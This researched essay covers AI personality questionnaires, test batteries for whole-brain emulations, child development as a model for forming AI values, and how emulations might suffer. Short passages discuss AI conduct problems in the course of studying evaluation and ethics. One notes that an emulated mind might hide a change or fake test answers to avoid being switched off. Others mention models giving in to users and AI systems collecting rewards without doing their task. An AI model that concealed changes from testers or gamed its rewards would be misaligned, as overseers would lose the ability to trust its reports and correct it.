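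This makes it possible to separate a trait from a habit of agreeing with everything. If F is the average answer to the normal items and R the average answer to the reversed ones, on a scale from 1 to 5, then

trait = 3 + (F − R)/2,  bias = (F + R)/2 − 3

An anxious person might average 4 on the normal items and 2 on the reversed ones, for a trait score of 4 and a bias of 0. A model that averages 4 on both has a trait score of 3, the midpoint, and a bias of 1. On a questionnaire with no reversed items, the two would look equally anxious.

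Across the five main personality traits, bias accounted for 81–90% of the differences between models and 9–16% of those between people. More capable models were less biased, but even the best differed from people. Bias can also make a test look reliable, because a model that always agrees gives perfectly consistent answers.

Other studies compared what models say about themselves with what they do. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on tasks involving risk, stereotypes, honesty and giving in to a user's opinion. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and behaviour were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the direction found in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Prompting a model to be agreeable greatly raised its agreeableness score but hardly changed how often it gave in.

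Defenders argue that the answer is better testing. Gregory Serapio-García and colleagues developed a method for checking whether a model's personality scores are reliable and predict its behaviour, and applied it to 18 models. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* calls it the first scientifically validated test of its kind. Serapio-García told St John's College, Cambridge that rules for AI personalities are pointless if nobody knows what they measure. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) also found fairly stable profiles, but acknowledges that they may reflect common patterns in language. By contrast, *ActTraitBench* (2026) cites earlier evidence that leading models often gave inconsistent results when retested.

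These findings are compatible if a model can have stable habits of answering that aren't personality traits. Han and colleagues also found that some larger models did better, with the largest Qwen model matching the human direction 82% of the time. Models may therefore have real dispositions that questionnaires measure badly. For now, a questionnaire is useful evidence about a model only if enough of its items are reversed and the scores predict the model's behaviour.

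A faithful emulation should answer as the original person did, so human questionnaires are a more reasonable choice. The reversed items would also help detect faults. If an emulation began agreeing with both "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool" when the original person never had, something would probably be wrong with it.

### A test battery for a copied person

Linssen and Koene propose giving an emulated person a wide range of established tests, along with questions about personal memories and areas of expertise. The aim is to match the original's scores rather than beat them, so a copy of a dyslexic person should also be dyslexic.

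People's scores vary from day to day, so testers would need to measure how much the original varied before the scan.

| Area | Before the scan | After the copy starts |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Ask about private events, including some that never happened, on several occasions | Ask again, and look for the same gaps and mistakes |
| Reasoning | Record accuracy, speed and typical errors on several versions of each test | Use a new version and compare all three |
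| Temperament | Combine questionnaires with behaviour and reports from friends | Repeat them at once and again after some months |
| Moral choices | Present the same kinds of dilemma several times | Compare the copy's answers with the original's, allowing for the original's inconsistency |
| Learning | Teach a skill over several weeks and test it later | Teach a similar new skill on the same schedule |

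Shared mistakes about the past would be especially strong evidence that an emulation matches the original person. A well-informed impostor could learn where the original went to school, but would be unlikely to misremember a teacher's name in the same way. Testers should keep the questions secret, including from anyone who tunes the emulation, or the results could become training data.

A copy should match the original's moral choices about as often as the original gave the same answer when a dilemma was repeated. Suppose the original did so 85% of the time. If the copy faces 100 such dilemmas, it should agree with one of the original's earlier sets of answers about 85 times, and chance alone would rarely take the number below 78. A copy that agreed 98 times would also be suspicious, because the original's own answers varied more than that.

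Learning takes the longest to test, but it is the only area where a frozen emulation would certainly fail. Emulating four weeks of life would cost about $6 million at the earlier estimate of $9,000 an hour.

Temperament is the hardest area to interpret. Linssen and Koene expect that becoming an emulation could change someone's personality, desires and goals, and suggest testing immediately to separate the effects of the new hardware from those of the experience. But the copy may still be struggling with an unfamiliar body at that point, which could distort the early results. Testing again later would help, as would comparing the copy with people who have been through other drastic changes, such as sudden paralysis.

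### How large a change would show up

The following example is illustrative, since nobody has tested an emulated person. Suppose each test has a test-retest reliability of 0.85, meaning that people's scores in two sessions have a correlation of 0.85. Measured in units of the standard deviation between people, 0.15 of the variance in each session is then noise. Noise from both sessions affects the difference between them, so the standard deviation of that difference is

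√(0.15 + 0.15) ≈ 0.55

If nothing about the person has changed, 95% of differences will be smaller than

1.96 × 0.55 ≈ 1.07 standard deviations

On an intelligence test with a standard deviation of 15 points, that is 16 points. If a person scored 115 before the scan and the copy scored 100 afterwards, testers would not have good reason to suspect a fault.

Averaging over twenty independent tests reduces the noise:

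1.96 × 0.55 ÷ √20 ≈ 0.24 standard deviations

The battery would therefore detect a shift in the same direction on every test if the average observed difference exceeded 0.24. But if the true shift were exactly 0.24, the battery would detect it only half the time. A true shift of about 0.34 would have an 80% chance of detection.

Tests taken on the same day are unlikely to be independent, since a bad night's sleep can lower every score. If the noise in each pair of tests had a correlation of just 0.2, the limit would rise from 0.24 to 0.53.

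Damage to a single ability is much easier to miss. A fall of one standard deviation on one test lowers the average of twenty by only 0.05. Testers could check each test separately, but with twenty tests there is a 64% chance that at least one will exceed the 1.07 limit by chance. To keep the chance of any false alarm at about 5%, they would have to raise the limit to 1.66. They would then detect a fall of one standard deviation only about 12% of the time.

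Holding four sessions before the scan and four after would raise the chance of detecting that fall to about 73%. People usually improve with practice, so testers would need different versions of each test and a comparison group of ordinary people on the same schedule. They could also restart the emulation from a saved state before each session so that it wouldn't remember the previous one.

### What the battery could and could not detect

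A good battery of tests could detect a general decline in ability, severe damage to one ability, widespread loss of personal memories or an inability to learn. Testers could check its sensitivity by running versions of the emulation with coarser time steps or less precise numbers, as Linssen and Koene suggest, and seeing which differences it detects.

Psychological testing would be much worse at finding small changes that cancel out. If a copy became slightly more generous to friends and slightly crueller to strangers, its average score for kindness might stay the same. Testing could also miss rare behaviour. Even if a copy behaved well in 300 independent trials, testers could be only 95% confident that it would behave badly less than 1% of the time, and a mind that makes thousands of decisions could still behave badly many times. The trials would also have to resemble the situations the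 copy will face, which may include having real power over others, and few experiments can offer that.

A copy might also have a reason to hide a change, such as being switched off if it failed a test. Psychologists can catch some faking by looking for inconsistent or exaggerated answers, but a careful person can avoid both. Linssen and Koene accept that a comprehensive battery of tests is necessary but not sufficient. It can't settle whether the copy is conscious or is the same person in the philosophical sense.

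Faulty update rules might also change a copy too slowly for a month of tests to detect, so testers would have to repeat the battery for years. They would also need to know how much people normally change over the same period, because a copy that never changed would be unlike the original.

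## What child development suggests about forming artificial minds and values

People who want an artificial mind with human values could copy the brain of an adult, whose development is largely over, or build a mind that has to develop. Copying an adult's brain keeps the results of an upbringing, so designers would not need to know how upbringing works. To build a developing mind, they would need to know what a child starts with, what it learns and when it has to learn it.

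Designers might need the same knowledge for some emulations. A generic emulation, built from many people's brain data, might have no single childhood behind it, so its designers might have to raise it, at least in part.

### What infants know and when they learn it

Core knowledge is a proposed set of mental systems that work very early in life and guide later learning. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke and others think infants have such systems for objects, space, number and other people. In a 1983 experiment, Philip Kellman and Spelke showed four-month-olds a rod moving from side to side behind a block that hid its middle. Once the infants lost interest, the experimenters took the block away and showed them either a whole rod or two short pieces. The infants looked longer at the two pieces, which suggests they had perceived a single rod and found the pieces new. This happened only if the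 visible ends had moved together. In later studies, newborns failed a similar test, so infants may learn to perceive the rod as whole in their first months.

In a violation-of-expectation test, experimenters show infants a possible event and an impossible one, and measure which one they look at longer. Renée Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman tested five-month-olds this way in 1985. The infants first watched a screen swing back and forth through a half-circle, like a drawbridge. The experimenters then put a box behind it. In the possible event, the screen stopped when it reached the box, and in the impossible event it swung all the way, as if the box had vanished. The infants looked longer at the impossible event, although they had already seen the full swing many times. This suggests that they remembered the hidden box and expected it to block the screen. Some psychologists think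 the infants simply preferred the more familiar movement, so looking times alone can't settle what an infant knows.

A sensitive period is a stage of life when experience has an unusually strong and lasting effect on the brain. In 1984 Janet Werker and Richard Tees tested babies from English-speaking homes on pairs of Hindi consonants that most English-speaking adults can't tell apart. Most babies aged six to eight months could distinguish them, but few aged ten to twelve months could. English-speaking adults can still learn Hindi, but these sounds are hard for them.

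### Intuitive-physics tests for AI

AI researchers have adapted the violation-of-expectation test for models that predict what happens next in a video. They measure a model's "surprise" by the size of its prediction error. For each pair of videos, one showing a possible event and the other an impossible one, a model passes if its average error is larger for the impossible event, so guessing would be right half the time.

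Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) tested in *IntPhys 2* whether models expect objects to persist when hidden, keep their properties, move along continuous paths and not pass through each other. Most models scored around 50%, while people scored 96%.

Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, tested whether video from a child's point of view would help. They trained a model called V-JEPA on 472 hours of video from cameras that three children wore on their heads, and it scored 50% on the same test. A larger version trained on more than 1.7 million hours of other video scored 52%. Neither more video nor video closer to what a child sees was enough for this type of model to do well.

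Su and colleagues suggest that infants may learn physics partly by comparing their own movements with what they see. This is plausible, but their experiment didn't test it. They also found that a model's errors followed almost the same pattern in the possible and impossible videos, so small amounts of noise could determine whether it passed.

Models that generate video make similar mistakes. In *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave 14 of them the first half of an animated scene and had them generate the rest. When three balls rolled into a tunnel, Gemini Omni Flash showed four at the end. In another scene, a turntable carried a ball hidden under a cup from the front to the back, but Seedance 2.5 showed the cup now at the front being lifted. Some of the models were at a disadvantage because they are designed to edit video rather than continue it.

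Zhang and colleagues then trained a model on 1.5 million scenes of this kind. Human raters ranked it third overall, first on scenes in which a moving screen covers still objects, and eighth on collisions. At five seconds each, the scenes gave the model about 2,100 hours of training in object permanence and solidity on top of its earlier training, whereas infants get no such training. The rankings show only which videos raters preferred, so even the top model may often get the physics wrong.

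### Learning from a child's own video

Researchers have had more success with other training tasks. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) describes a 2024 model that learned from 61 hours of one child's video to connect words with what they refer to. *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025) extended this approach to three children, with seven times as much data.

*Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on 868 hours of video from 34 children, equivalent to about three months of waking life. The model receives one complete frame and a tenth of another from up to 0.45 seconds later, and has to fill in the rest, so it must use a few small patches to infer what has moved. Once the model was trained, the researchers could find an object's outline by shifting one patch and seeing which other parts of the image the model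 moved with it. Infants used the same cue in the rod experiment, where they treated parts that moved together as one object.

The model was over 90% accurate at judging which of two points was farther away, and it scored close to 100% on most parts of a physics test involving a hand and one or two objects. It did about as well on most tasks after training on 132 hours of video from a single child, even when it saw the clips only once and roughly in the order the child had experienced them.

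V-JEPA did worse on the physics test after training on the same children's videos, so the training task matters as well as the data. But this test is much easier than IntPhys 2. It covers only a fraction of a second, and a prediction counts as correct if it is closer to the real outcome than the unchanged first frame is. It also doesn't test object permanence, because the model has no memory beyond the two frames it receives.

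The model's abilities emerged at different times. Depth judgment reached 80% of its eventual improvement after 4.6% of training, physics after 8.7%, motion tracking after 17.4% and finding whole objects after 69.8%. Aw and colleagues warn that this order partly reflects how hard each test is, so it may not match the order in which infants develop these abilities. Nobody has yet given infants and the model matching tests.

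Aw and colleagues specified the model's architecture, its learning method and the procedures for extracting answers, but gave it no built-in facts about objects. Their results weaken the argument that infants' experience is too limited to teach them detailed knowledge of objects, so they must be born with it. The results don't show that infants learn the way the model does.

### Training on child-sized amounts of text

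Children can learn a language from fewer than 100 million words, while large language models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025). BabyLM is a competition, started in 2023, to train the best language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. Organisers test grammar mainly with pairs of sentences, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks", and check to which one the model assigns a higher probability.

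Wilcox and colleagues (2025), who organised the first round, concluded that models can learn robust grammar from a human-sized amount of text, though not yet in a way that resembles how children learn. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) reviewed later rounds and related studies in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*. Models trained on childlike text still generally fell short of people, and such text had mixed effects on their scores. Manually ordering the text by difficulty didn't consistently help either. Speech to children made up only about 10% of the second-round winner's training text.

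Many entrants also train their models on the same text up to ten times. A model trained ten times on 100 million words processes a billion words in total, whereas a child hears each conversation once. The organisers have argued that people can revisit language in memory, but Bazin and colleagues object that the organisers did not justify treating this as equivalent to repeated training.

Children can also see what people are talking about. *Augustinian BabyLM* (2026) gave small language models visual features to start from, which improved their knowledge of objects' properties, such as bananas being yellow, in all nine versions tested.

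Live interaction may matter too. In 2003 Patricia Kuhl and colleagues had Mandarin speakers read to and play with nine-month-old American babies over 12 sessions. These babies learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds, but babies who received the sessions as video or audio recordings did not. A model that learns only from recordings lacks live interaction, as the second group did.

### Comparing models with children

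Children usually develop simple abilities before the more advanced ones that seem to depend on them. *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested 230 models on 12 abilities, ranging from object permanence to mechanical reasoning. The models did worst on abilities that children develop early, and increasing model size improved these abilities less than later ones. A model's score on an advanced ability was also only weakly related to its scores on the simpler abilities that supposedly support it.

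Newer models have closed some of these gaps quickly. In January, *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reported that the best model scored 49.7% on visual puzzles such as following a tangled line. Six-year-olds did better than the model, and adults scored 94.1%. In July, the AI developer Kimi (2026) reported scores of 90.5% for Claude Fable 5 and 88.9% for GPT 5.6 Sol. These models could use Python code to analyse the images, so they may have solved the puzzles in ways a child wouldn't.

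Tan, Cardinal and colleagues (2026), in *LEVANTE-bench*, compared models' mistakes with those of 1,547 children aged 5 to 12. For each question they calculated

D = Σ d log(d/m)

where d is the share of children who chose an answer, m is the share of the model's attempts that gave it, and the sum covers all the answers. D is zero if the shares match exactly. Suppose 60% of children choose the right answer, 30% choose one wrong answer and 10% choose another. A model that is also right 60% of the time but chooses the wrong answers in the opposite proportions has a D of 0.22. It has the same accuracy as the children but makes different mistakes.

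In mathematics, understanding sentences and reasoning about other people's beliefs, the smallest models made mistakes like those of less able children, who were often younger. Larger models' mistakes were more like those of more able children. Developers trained each model separately, so this does not show that models develop as children do. Children and models also found different questions difficult, with children doing relatively better at addition and models at fractions. When rotating shapes mentally, all the models were close to guessing.

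### Goals based on mammalian emotions

All these tests concern perception, language and reasoning, and a mind could be good at all three without caring about anyone. In *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety*, Sarma, Safron and Hay (2018) proposed pairing research on brains with research on values. One group of researchers would simulate worms, flies and zebrafish, including their bodies, in virtual environments. Another would base the goals of AI systems on what neuroscientists learn about emotion.

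Sarma and colleagues suggested dividing human values into three layers. The first and most basic is the reward systems that all mammals share, which the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp classified as seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. The second is the social behaviour that people build on these systems, such as belonging to groups and giving gifts. The third comes from thousands of years of reasoning and culture.

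An AI system that started with this structure might need fewer examples to learn what people value, and might therefore make fewer harmful mistakes while learning. Sarma and colleagues also wanted to run AI safety tests on the simulated animals. For example, researchers could compare how easily different species become addicted, since addiction resembles an AI system collecting rewards without doing its task.

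Researchers are still far from combining the two halves of this plan. Insects share some of the chemistry of motivation with mammals, but programmers supplied the punishment signal even in the fly model that learned to avoid an odour. Mammalian emotions also include rage and fear, so developers would have to decide which emotions to copy and how strong to make them.

Sarma and colleagues acknowledged that many findings in psychology and biology may not be reliable, and wanted researchers to repeat the important ones first. In 2007, for example, Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom tested whether infants prefer kindness by showing them one wooden character helping another up a hill and a third pushing it down. All 12 six-month-olds and 14 of 16 ten-month-olds reached for the helper. When 37 laboratories later repeated the experiment, only about 49% of infants chose the helper.

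### Inborn social drives

In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022) and later essays, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives a more specific theory of where kindness comes from. He thinks about 96% of the brain by volume, including the cortex, starts life with almost no useful knowledge and learns from experience. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains inborn drives and supplies the rewards that shape this learning. In his theory, children learn from other people what counts as kind, and they come to care about it because inborn drives make other people's happiness and approval rewarding and their distress unpleasant.

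If Byrnes is right, a loving upbringing wouldn't be enough to make a machine kind. A system that learned from rewards but had no social drives could find out what hurts people and use that knowledge for any purpose. Byrnes points to people with psychopathic traits, some of whom grew up in ordinary families and understand other people's feelings without caring about them. A 2005 study of seven-year-old British twins supports this. Essi Viding and colleagues attributed about two thirds of the difference between extremely callous children and others to genes, and none to the home that twins share.

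The weakest part of the theory is the biology, since nobody has identified the circuits behind most of these drives and Byrnes's own account of them is speculative. Language models also complicate the theory, because they learned much of their considerate behaviour by imitating human text, without a hypothalamus to supply such drives. Byrnes's argument applies most directly to systems that learn mainly from rewards, as he thinks brains do.

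### Evidence from early deprivation

Inborn drives aren't enough either, as studies of children in Romanian institutions show. These children had few caregivers, who changed often and had little time for each child. Comparing them with adopted children could be misleading, because families may have chosen the healthiest children. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project, led by Charles Nelson, Nathan Fox and Charles Zeanah, avoided this problem by randomly assigning children to foster care or continued institutional care.

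The researchers recruited 136 children aged 6 to 31 months, all living in institutions. They assigned half to foster families, which the project trained and paid, and half to continue with their usual care. They also followed 72 children from the same city who had never lived in an institution.

| Result | Usual care | Foster care | Never in an institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average IQ at four and a half | 73 | 81 | 109 |
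| Secure attachment to a caregiver at three and a half | 18% | 49% | 65% |

Foster care also affected how children treated others. At about age 12, boys in the foster group showed fewer callous traits than boys in the usual-care group, but girls showed no such difference.

Children who moved to foster families earlier generally did better. At three and a half, those placed before 18 months had an average IQ of 94, compared with 80 for those placed after 30 months. This fits a sensitive period, but the evidence for one is weaker than the evidence that foster care helps, because the researchers didn't assign the age of placement at random. Children placed earlier had also spent less time in an institution and more time with a family.

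The benefits of foster care are probably larger than these results suggest, because many children in the usual-care group later left the institutions and the researchers still counted them in that group. But foster families provided affection, conversation and play together, so the trial can't show which of these mattered most.

These findings are compatible with the twin study. Most of the twins lived in ordinary homes, where differences in parenting may have had little effect on extreme callousness. The Romanian children lacked things that almost every home provides. Together, the studies suggest that children need both working social drives and adequate care.

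### What would carry over to a machine

| Influence on a child's values | AI trained from scratch | Faithful copy of an adult |
|---|---|---|
| Inborn social drives | Designers would have to identify them and build them in | Inherits them, if the model includes the right cells and chemical signals |
| A body with hunger, pain and touch | Needs a simulated body or other sources of motivation | Keeps what the original learned, but still needs bodily signals |
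| Responsive caregivers | Needs people, or other AI systems, to take this role | Keeps the effects of the original's childhood |
| Sensitive periods | Designers decide when learning should slow down | Inherits an adult's limits, if the update rules are right |

An emulated adult would not need to go through childhood again, although isolation could still harm it. It would also keep any lasting damage from the original person's childhood.

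Byrnes's theory also suggests that an emulation needs an accurate hypothalamus. A model could meet the 90% standard without the hypothalamus, or include its wiring but miss the neuropeptides, such as oxytocin, that many of its neurons release. An emulation with an accurate cortex but an inaccurate hypothalamus might behave kindly at first, because it would retain the original person's habits and beliefs. Those habits could then fade as it learned from experiences that no longer came with social rewards.

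Update rules based on neurons of the wrong age could cause a similar problem. Modellers may measure plasticity in young neurons grown in dishes, where connections may change more easily than in an adult brain. An emulation that used those rules might lose its inherited values too easily.

Someone could also emulate an infant's brain and raise it. It would have inborn human drives, but its builders would have to supply everything else, including a body that grows. They also couldn't save time by running it faster, because human caregivers would seem to respond very slowly to a child living at 4.5 times normal speed. At the earlier estimate of $350 million a year for computing, raising it to age 18 in real time would cost about $6.3 billion.

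## How an emulated mind could be impaired or suffer

Nobody has emulated a human brain, so the best evidence about what could go wrong comes from people whose brains, bodies or surroundings have changed in similar ways. These comparisons are inexact, because an injury or a drug rarely changes a brain exactly as a modelling error would.

### Missing update rules and amnesia

A frozen emulation would have something like the amnesia of Henry Molaison. *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M* reports that he could hold new information in mind for only about 30 seconds. According to *A Case of Post-Traumatic Retrograde and Anterograde Loss of Autobiographical Memory*, he didn't recognise the hospital staff and couldn't find the bathroom, although his personality and general knowledge were unharmed.

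A frozen emulation would be worse off than Molaison, who could still learn motor skills and gradually learned the layout of his house. Other amnesic patients also learn without knowing it. *The Temporal Dynamics Model of Emotional Memory Processing* recounts how the psychologist Édouard Claparède pricked a patient with a hidden pin while shaking her hand. She was later reluctant to shake hands with him but didn't remember the pin. In *New Learning of Music after Bilateral Medial Temporal Lobe Damage*, an amnesic viola player improved at new pieces with practice and kept the improvement for two weeks, without recognising the music. This kind of learning depends on lasting changes in other parts of the brain, which a frozen emulation couldn't make either, so it would never become wary even if someone hurt it in the same way every day.

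A short conversation might not reveal an emulated mind's impairment. *Memory as Social Glue* describes K.C., who lost nearly all of his hippocampus in a motorcycle accident. His intellect, language and working memory are intact, and he interacts well with people, though he rarely starts a conversation. He used to be an extroverted thrill-seeker and is now reserved. His injuries were widespread, so memory loss may not have caused that change.

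### Wrong chemistry

An emulation might be able to learn but have slightly wrong values for its chemical signals. Drug experiments give some idea of how much these errors could matter.

Selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs), which are common antidepressants, leave more serotonin available between neurons. In 2015 Molly Crockett and colleagues gave healthy volunteers one dose of the SSRI citalopram or a placebo, then measured how much money they would give up to prevent electric shocks. People on the placebo gave up about 35 pence per shock to spare themselves and 44 pence to spare a stranger. People on citalopram gave up 60 pence for themselves and 73 pence for the stranger. In a parallel experiment, the dopamine-raising drug levodopa removed the extra concern for the stranger: people gave up about 35 pence in either case.

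If a single dose can do this, an emulation with the wrong serotonin or dopamine settings could keep all the original's memories and still act on different values. However, these were average effects on one laboratory task, and the brain adjusts to a drug over several weeks. There is also some evidence of longer-term effects. In a 2009 trial, Tony Tang and colleagues found that depressed patients on the SSRI paroxetine became less prone to negative emotions, and that this change was larger than in placebo patients whose depression had improved equally.

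Benzodiazepines, which doctors prescribe for anxiety and insomnia, strengthen the brain's main inhibitory signal. They can also stop people who are awake and talking from forming memories. In a 2004 meta-analysis of 13 studies, Melinda Barker and colleagues found that long-term users scored about 0.74 standard deviations below comparison groups on cognitive tests. Some of that gap may come from the conditions that led people to take the drugs. If a fault lowered an emulation's scores by this much, a single test would probably not reveal it, but a battery of twenty could if most scores fell.

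Other chemical differences seem to matter much less. The COMT gene affects how quickly the brain breaks down dopamine, and in 2001 Michael Egan and colleagues reported that a common variant explained about 4% of the variation in one type of error on a card-sorting test. When Jennifer Barnett and colleagues combined the available studies in 2008, they found little if any link between the variant and cognitive ability. These findings may understate the harm to an emulation, though, because people with either variant have had it since conception and their brains developed around it. An emulation would get its wrong value suddenly, in adulthood, so the fault would be more like a drug whose effects didn't wear off.

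Modellers could also get the chemistry of sleep wrong. In a 2003 experiment, Hans Van Dongen and colleagues restricted volunteers' sleep for two weeks. Those who got six hours or less a night eventually did as badly on some tests as people who had gone up to two nights without sleep, yet they reported feeling only slightly sleepy. An emulation with faulty sleep chemistry might likewise be impaired but sincerely report that it felt fine.

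### A missing body or missing senses

In the early 1950s, Donald Hebb's laboratory at McGill University paid male students $20 a day to lie on a bed in a small, lit room. They wore translucent goggles, gloves and cardboard cuffs, and heard little but a steady hum. Few lasted more than two or three days. They found it hard to concentrate, and many saw patterns or whole scenes that weren't there.

Expectation may explain part of this. In 1964 Martin Orne and Karl Scheibe put volunteers in an ordinary room for four hours. Those given a "panic button" and a release form to sign showed more symptoms than those who believed they were in a control group. But the McGill students could still feel the bed, their breathing and their hunger, and they knew they could leave, none of which would be true of an emulation with no inputs.

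An emulated mind might feel pain if its simulated body lacked parts, such as legs. Most amputees still feel the lost limb, and Katleho Limakatso and colleagues estimated in a 2020 review that 64% of amputees have pain in it. Damaged nerves in the stump probably contribute, and an emulation wouldn't have those unless its builders modelled them. But it would still have the brain areas that represent the limb, and those might be enough to cause pain.

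In locked-in syndrome, usually after a stroke in the brainstem, a person is awake and can think but can move little except their eyes. Marie-Aurélie Bruno and colleagues reported in 2011 that 47 of 65 patients described themselves as happy and 18 as unhappy. Fewer than half of those invited gave usable answers, and the unhappiest may have been less likely to reply. These patients could also communicate, and most had families or carers, whereas an emulation whose output had failed could not ask for help.

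In *Embodiment in Whole-Brain Emulation and its Implications for Death Anxiety*, Linssen and Lemmens (2016) conclude that an uploaded person would need some kind of body, because the brain areas for sensation and movement are closely connected with those for planning and judgment. Locked-in patients show that an adult can keep thinking after losing nearly all movement. However, most of them can still feel their bodies, so their cases are weak evidence that a mind could do without any body.

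### Isolation and altered speed

An emulation might have an excellent simulated body but nobody to talk to, which makes solitary confinement a worrying comparison. In a 2014 study of New York City's jails, Fatos Kaba and colleagues found that the 7.3% of jail stays that included solitary confinement accounted for 53.3% of acts of self-harm. But prisoners who are already distressed may be more likely to end up in solitary, and some harm themselves to get out of it. A year-long study in Colorado, led by Maureen O'Keefe, found that isolated prisoners did not deteriorate more than comparison groups, though critics pointed out that some comparison prisoners had also spent time in isolation.

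People who spend the winter at Antarctic stations do much better. Lawrence Palinkas and colleagues found that about 5% of 313 people at two American stations developed a psychiatric disorder. All 313 had passed medical and psychological screening, had chosen to go, had company and knew when they would leave. An emulation project could provide similar conditions, but an emulation that was never asked, in an experiment with no end date, would be in a situation closer to a prisoner's.

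Running an emulation faster than normal speed would make it more isolated. At 4.5 times normal speed, a colleague's one-minute pause would feel like four and a half minutes, and a weekend with nobody in the laboratory would feel like nine days. Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain* lists monotony and communication between minds that run at different speeds among Anders Sandberg's concerns. The simplest precaution is to run an emulation at normal speed whenever it depends on people for company.

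### Mental illness in a faithful copy

An emulation could develop a mental disorder even if its builders made no mistakes. *Does whole brain emulation entail the emulation of mental disorders?* (Krzanowski and Krzanowski, 2023) argues that if all mental functions are functions of the brain, and the human brain is prone to mental disorder, then a copy that reproduces all of those functions must be prone to it too. The paper adds that an emulation, like anything people build, will also have flaws of its own, some of which may amount to mental disorders.

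The argument is hard to fault because it nearly follows from the definition of a faithful emulation. It doesn't show how often emulations would become ill, because that also depends on how they live. For example, a 2018 Danish study by Rikke Hilker and colleagues found that when one identical twin had schizophrenia, the other also had it in about a third of cases. Two copies of one person would share wiring and memories as well as genes, so their risks would probably be more alike than those of twins.

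If someone ran many copies of one person, a mental illness could affect nearly all of them at once. Krzanowski and Krzanowski cite an estimate that 21% of American adults had a mental illness in 2020. At that rate, about 210 of 1,000 different people might be ill in a given year. Among 1,000 copies of one person living in similar conditions, the number could be close to zero or close to 1,000. Screening the original would lower the risk, but the copies could still develop an illness later.

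Treatment would depend on how much biology the model contained. An SSRI works by blocking serotonin transporters, so a simulated one wouldn't work on an emulation without them. Doctors might have to rely on talking therapies, or edit the emulated brain directly and risk changing the person.

### Warning signs and hidden faults

| Fault | What a team could monitor | What might hide it |
|---|---|---|
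| No update rules | Repeated questions, no improvement with practice | Short conversations and frequent restarts |
| Wrong chemistry | Slower reactions, poorer recall, changes in mood or generosity | The emulation may feel normal |
| Missing senses or body parts | Hallucinations, pain in an absent limb, strong activity in sensory areas without input | A broken output channel |
| Isolation or a mismatch in speed | Withdrawal, irritability, complaints that time drags | Training that rewards cheerful answers |
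| Mental illness | Lasting changes in sleep, motivation or beliefs | Symptoms that look like a normal reaction to being copied |
| Too much excitation | Many neurons firing in step, as in a seizure | Seizures that cause only brief blankness |

Behaviour would be least reliable as a guide to what an emulation feels if the emulation could feel but not respond. This happens in people. In 2024 Yelena Bodien and colleagues reported on 241 patients with brain injuries who showed no visible response to commands. When asked to do something such as imagine playing tennis, 60 of them followed the instruction, according to brain recordings. The same test would be easier to run on an emulation, because a team could read every simulated neuron. A clear response would be good evidence that the emulation understood, but the lack of one wouldn't prove that it was unaware.

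Researchers could look for pain in the same way. In 2013 Tor Wager and colleagues found a pattern in brain scans that distinguished painful heat from harmless warmth with at least 94% accuracy. They developed it with healthy volunteers, so it might not work on a badly distorted brain. It was also not designed to detect dread, grief or loneliness.

A speech system that turned a damaged emulation's confused brain activity into fluent sentences could make the emulation seem well, much as the decoder made the digital sphinx walk.

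### Sandberg's proposals for animals and people

A team will probably build many faulty emulations before a good one, and if emulations can suffer, each faulty one could be harmed. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposed that researchers assume an emulation could have the same mental properties as the animal it copies, and treat it accordingly, unless they have evidence against this. Under this principle, pinching an emulated mouse's tail would be as wrong as pinching a real mouse's tail.

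Sandberg told Ars Technica that if an emulation's internal electrical activity were nothing like that of the animal it copied, the copy would probably be too poor to matter. He said activity resembling an epileptic seizure would also suggest that the emulation wasn't conscious, but he found that case more worrying because the model would be closer to a real brain.

Rules for animal research offer a model for protecting emulations. *The Interests of Digital Minds* explains that in the United Kingdom, experiments on living vertebrates require licences for the project, the researchers and the laboratory, as well as an assessment of harms and benefits. Researchers must also replace animals where they can, use fewer of them and reduce their suffering. Invertebrates have much less protection, so worm and fly emulations would face few restrictions under the same rules.

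Sandberg also suggested virtual painkillers, which would block the signals that correspond to pain or leave them out of the model. They could block pain more completely than real painkillers, with fewer side effects. But they wouldn't relieve fear or boredom, and they would make the emulation less faithful. People born unable to feel pain often injure themselves badly because they don't learn to avoid harm, so an emulation without pain might also learn abnormally.

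In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg says that early scans of human brains could produce brain-damaged copies whom we would have a duty to look after. If it would be wrong to let a person in the same condition die, it would be wrong to delete the copy. BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* quotes him as worrying that researchers could end up with a growing number of emulated "patients" who need a lot of resources and have little hope of a cure. If computing costs $350 million a year per emulation, as estimated earlier, ten patients would cost $3.5 billion a year.

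Pausing the emulations would be far cheaper. Storing 3 petabytes at $20 per terabyte per month costs about $720,000 a year, and a paused emulation presumably feels nothing. Sandberg was unsure whether it would be acceptable to store a damaged copy and try to make a better one. Pausing a damaged copy seems clearly better than deleting it, since someone might later find a way to repair it, and better than leaving it to suffer. Pausing is harder to justify if the copy wants to go on living.

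Saved copies also complicate the ethics of death, because an emulation could be destroyed and then restored from a backup, losing only what it had experienced since the backup was made. Sandberg asked whether an emulation could volunteer for a painful or fatal experiment if it would be restored afterwards. Restoring it wouldn't undo the pain, because someone would still have felt it. Deleting the memory would also leave no one able to describe the pain first-hand.

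### When safety work harms the emulation

To find out whether an emulation would behave well if it thought nobody was watching, developers might have to lie to it, erase its memory and try again. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that making a mind safe in this way would be very hard to reconcile with treating it decently.

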